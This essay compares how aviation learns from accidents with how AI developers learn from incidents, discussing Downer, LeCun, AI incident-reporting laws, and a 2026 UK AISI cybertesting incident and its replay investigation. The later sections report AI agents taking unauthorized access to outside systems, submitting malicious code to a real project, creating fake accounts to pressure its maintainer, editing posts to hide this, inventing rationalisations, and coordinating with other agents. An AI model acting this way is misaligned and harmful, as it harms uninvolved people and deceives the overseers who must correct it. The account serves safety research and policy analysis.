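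Most wrong assumptions of this kind are harmless. But someone who claims a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours has to be right about nearly all of them, and more tests won't help if they share the same mistaken assumption. In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) makes a similar point about redundancy, the practice of carrying spares of critical parts. In June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash near Java and lost all four engines. The crew glided for several minutes, restarted the engines and landed safely. Any calculation that treated engine failures as independent would have put the probability of losing all four close to zero.

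Downer concludes that the reliability of airliners comes mainly from decades of industry practice. Manufacturers change their designs slowly. Airlines fly large numbers of similar aircraft, so rare faults eventually appear. Investigators work out what happened, and manufacturers include the correction in the next design, which resembles the last one. Formal safety assessments are part of this process, but in Downer's view they could not have produced the same reliability alone.

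Downer thinks that understanding why airliners don't crash should make people doubt claims of extreme reliability for other dangerous technologies. Countries have built relatively few nuclear reactors, for example, in many different designs, and have had few serious accidents to learn from. Reactor designers can use the same calculations as aircraft makers, but without a comparable service record to correct them.

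Downer's account can explain the Boeing 777's early safety, although the aircraft seems to count against it. The 777 entered service in 1995, and no passenger died in a crash of one until 2013, so it was evidently very safe before it had much of a record of its own. But its designers drew on almost 40 years of experience with large jets. The 737 MAX is harder for the account to explain, because a small change to an old design still caused two crashes.

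It is also debatable how many accidents were unforeseeable. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a disaster*, examines Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large section of its roof over Hawaii in 1988, killing a flight attendant. Boeing had designed the fuselage so that a tear would stop at the next reinforcing strip, but many tiny cracks had joined up and the tear kept going. Downer argues that a failure like this can happen without anyone making an error, since engineers can have good reasons for a belief that turns out to be false. US investigators put more blame on people, finding that Aloha's inspections should have caught the damage. Boeing had already warned airlines about the joints that failed.

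Even where Downer is right, service experience does not replace understanding. After the Elba crash, engineers guessed the cause wrong, and another Comet crashed near Naples, killing its passengers. The crashes led to better designs only because engineers were eventually able to find the crack and explain how it had grown.

### Models that last for months

Downer's conditions are hard for AI developers to meet. Airlines have flown the Airbus A320 since 1988, while AI companies often replace a model within months. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows by a factor of about ten each year:

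2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

A company that spent a year learning how one model fails would be applying those lessons to a model that works on tasks ten times as long. Longer tasks give a model more chances to go wrong and make its work harder for people to check.

AI models build up service experience much faster than aircraft. If people have a billion conversations a day with a chat model, a fault that occurs once in a million conversations will occur about a thousand times on the first day. But someone has to notice it, and AI faults can be less obvious than a crash. A patient who takes bad medical advice may never connect the harm with the model. Some harms also appear only after the model is no longer in use.

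The other difficulty is carrying lessons forward from one model to the next, and it also limits the bootstrapping of confidence described earlier. An aircraft maker that reuses a wing can say which old results still apply. This is harder for a company that trains a new model from scratch, because every weight may be different even if the training method is nearly the same.

Some AI users could adopt aviation's slower pace of change. A hospital could keep one model version for several years, record its errors and change it only for a good reason. It would miss improvements, including safety improvements, and the supplier would have to keep the old version available. The tradeoff may be worthwhile for drug doses but not for drafting emails.

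### LeCun and the turbojet

Yann LeCun draws a more hopeful conclusion from aviation. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs AMI Labs. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes his remark that worrying about controlling superhuman AI now is like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, 19 years before the first jet airplane flew. He expected AI to become safe as cars and airplanes did, through "a process of iterative refinement".

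In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun imagined someone in 1960 building the first transatlantic jet and putting a thousand people in it without any tests. He said nobody would do that, and nobody will switch on an untested superintelligent AI either. Making turbojets reliable took decades of difficult engineering that most people would not understand. He proposed building AI systems with fixed objectives so that they could not produce an output that broke their guardrails, and he compared writing these guardrails to writing laws.

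The first transatlantic jet service, in October 1958, used a Comet. De Havilland had tested the original Comet carefully, but the version that crossed the Atlantic was safer partly because of what was learned from the crashes near Elba and Naples, which killed 56 people. TIME's editors added a note to their interview with LeCun saying that aviation's trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. LeCun is right that refinement works, but a society might reasonably want to know how many people will die in the process and who they will be.

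The comparison also relies on a technology that turned out well. Engineers refined passenger airships for more than 30 years, but airlines still abandoned them after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. Someone who looked only at technologies still in wide use would conclude that refinement nearly always succeeds. The turbojet's success is therefore weak evidence about AI unless the two are alike in the ways that matter, though this doesn't show that AI will fail.

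Refinement also requires people to survive each failure and find out what happened. An airliner crash kills at most a few hundred people, and everyone else can learn from it. An AI system that helped someone start a pandemic could kill far more before anyone corrected the fault. One that escaped control might also prevent people from correcting it.

LeCun doesn't accept that AI will fail this way. In his most recent comments on the subject, made in Seoul on October 12, 2026, he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He called an AI takeover science fiction and argued that a system able to dominate humanity can't appear suddenly because progress comes gradually in many separate fields. LeCun expects people to keep directing machines even in a future where machines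 match them in every domain, which he and Manyika discuss in *Learning Abstractions* (2026).

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether small failures will come before large ones, and whether people will understand them in time. The gradual progress LeCun describes would make that more likely. But a tenfold increase in task length each year leaves little time between one failure and the next generation of models, even if the increase is smooth.

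### How aviation turns an accident into a correction

Aviation needed institutions as well as time to learn from its failures. Investigators first need a record of what happened. David Warren, an Australian scientist who worked on the Comet airliner crashes, realized that a recording of the pilots' last words might have explained what went wrong, and he built an early cockpit voice recorder in the 1950s. Newer US airliners must also carry a flight data recorder that stores at least 88 kinds of measurement, such as speed, control positions and engine settings.

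Someone independent then has to examine the record. Under international rules, accident investigators should aim to prevent further accidents, not assign blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board leads the investigation. The manufacturer and airline supply experts, but they don't write the conclusions. The board is separate from the FAA, so it can criticize the regulator, but it can only recommend changes, not order them.

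The industry also collects reports of near misses so that it can learn about hazards before they cause crashes. Six weeks before the TWA crash in Virginia, a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA, and 92 people died. In 1976, the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has since received more than two million reports. Pilots and others send them to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the information. The FAA normally doesn't penalize a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

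A regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition in every aircraft of the same type. This can happen quickly. The A320 recall of November 2025 followed an incident on October 30, when a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots. They diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to the hospital.

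Airbus traced the problem to a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons. It concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt the computer's data when the computer ran a recent software version. On November 28, Airbus alerted airlines, and EASA issued an emergency directive. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service. Most needed only the previous software version, which took mechanics two or three hours to install, though some older aircraft needed new hardware. By December 1, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

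Airlines could act this quickly because they knew which software each aircraft had and could return to an earlier version with a good record. They didn't need to be certain of the cause. Some radiation experts pointed out that the Sun had been fairly quiet on October 30 and suspected a cosmic ray from deep space, but the same correction would protect against radiation from either source.

AI companies can sometimes do the same. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it made the model flatter users excessively. This is possible when the model runs on the company's own computers, but a company can't recall a model whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded.

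### What AI developers have to report

AI incident reporting has developed a little since then, but it mainly covers the equivalent of crashes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, but it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by harms such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure.

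These laws would not cover most near misses, from which aviation has learned a great deal. AI also lacks a neutral body like NASA to which engineers throughout the industry could report their own mistakes and expect protection from penalties. Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on news reports, so they contain mostly what journalists have discovered.

One advantage AI companies have over airlines is that they can search enormous numbers of their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the company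 found the fourth case only while preparing material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic chose to publish this and to bring in an outside investigator, METR. It gave METR eight weeks, with a possible extension, access to a wide range of transcripts, and permission to hear confidential information from employees. These terms are generous for a voluntary arrangement, but an airline doesn't get to decide whether accident investigators may come.

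### The UK test of July 2026

The incident mentioned earlier at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, received something close to an accident investigation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff were running cybersecurity challenges in which an AI agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. They had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyberattack filters to measure the models' full abilities. On July 28, security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped the tests within an hour.

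The staff then reviewed all 122 runs. In ten of them, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

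UK AISI blamed some of its own decisions for the agent's misbehavior. In some runs, faulty instructions had made the challenge look impossible to solve legitimately, although the agent also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. Nobody had told the agent not to deceive people. The institute had also judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered this soon enough as models improved.

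LeCun had a similar explanation for that summer's incidents. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents did what people had asked, that the "sandboxes", the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky, and that the incidents were totally preventable. In the UK case, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so no agent broke out of its sandbox, but better controls would still have prevented the attack. The institute has since decided that staff must justify internet access for each test, and it is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. These controls don't explain why the model attacked a stranger when it was able to.

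Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI tried to find out by replaying the incident (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). During a long task, an agent writes summaries of its own progress. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it and let the model continue. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model about the situation instead.

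The edits inserted as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They note that such an instruction would normally come from the user or the developer, so this result may not show how the model treats an ordinary prohibition.

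The researchers also examined how the model justified its attacks. Mythos 5 often claimed that the maintainer was part of the simulation. One common argument was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a person who uses such an assistant would have the same file. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably reflects training that rewards completing tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to confirm this.

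To find out whether this was peculiar to one incident, they also put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
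| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly because of perceived practical difficulties, so it might do worse in an easier setting. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its output correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

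In some ways this is better than an aviation investigation, because researchers can return a model to the moment before an incident, change one fact and let it continue. Nobody can do that with a crashed airliner and its crew. But a flight recorder measures speed and altitude independently of what the pilots say, while Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, which they had no sure way to verify. AISI was also investigating its own test, and Anthropic its own model. They shared their findings with each other, and AISI is giving METR access for an independent review.

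The investigators could not tell whether Anthropic's newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right. BOAC's engineers similarly had an improved Comet in March 1954 but did not know whether they had fixed the cause of the crash.
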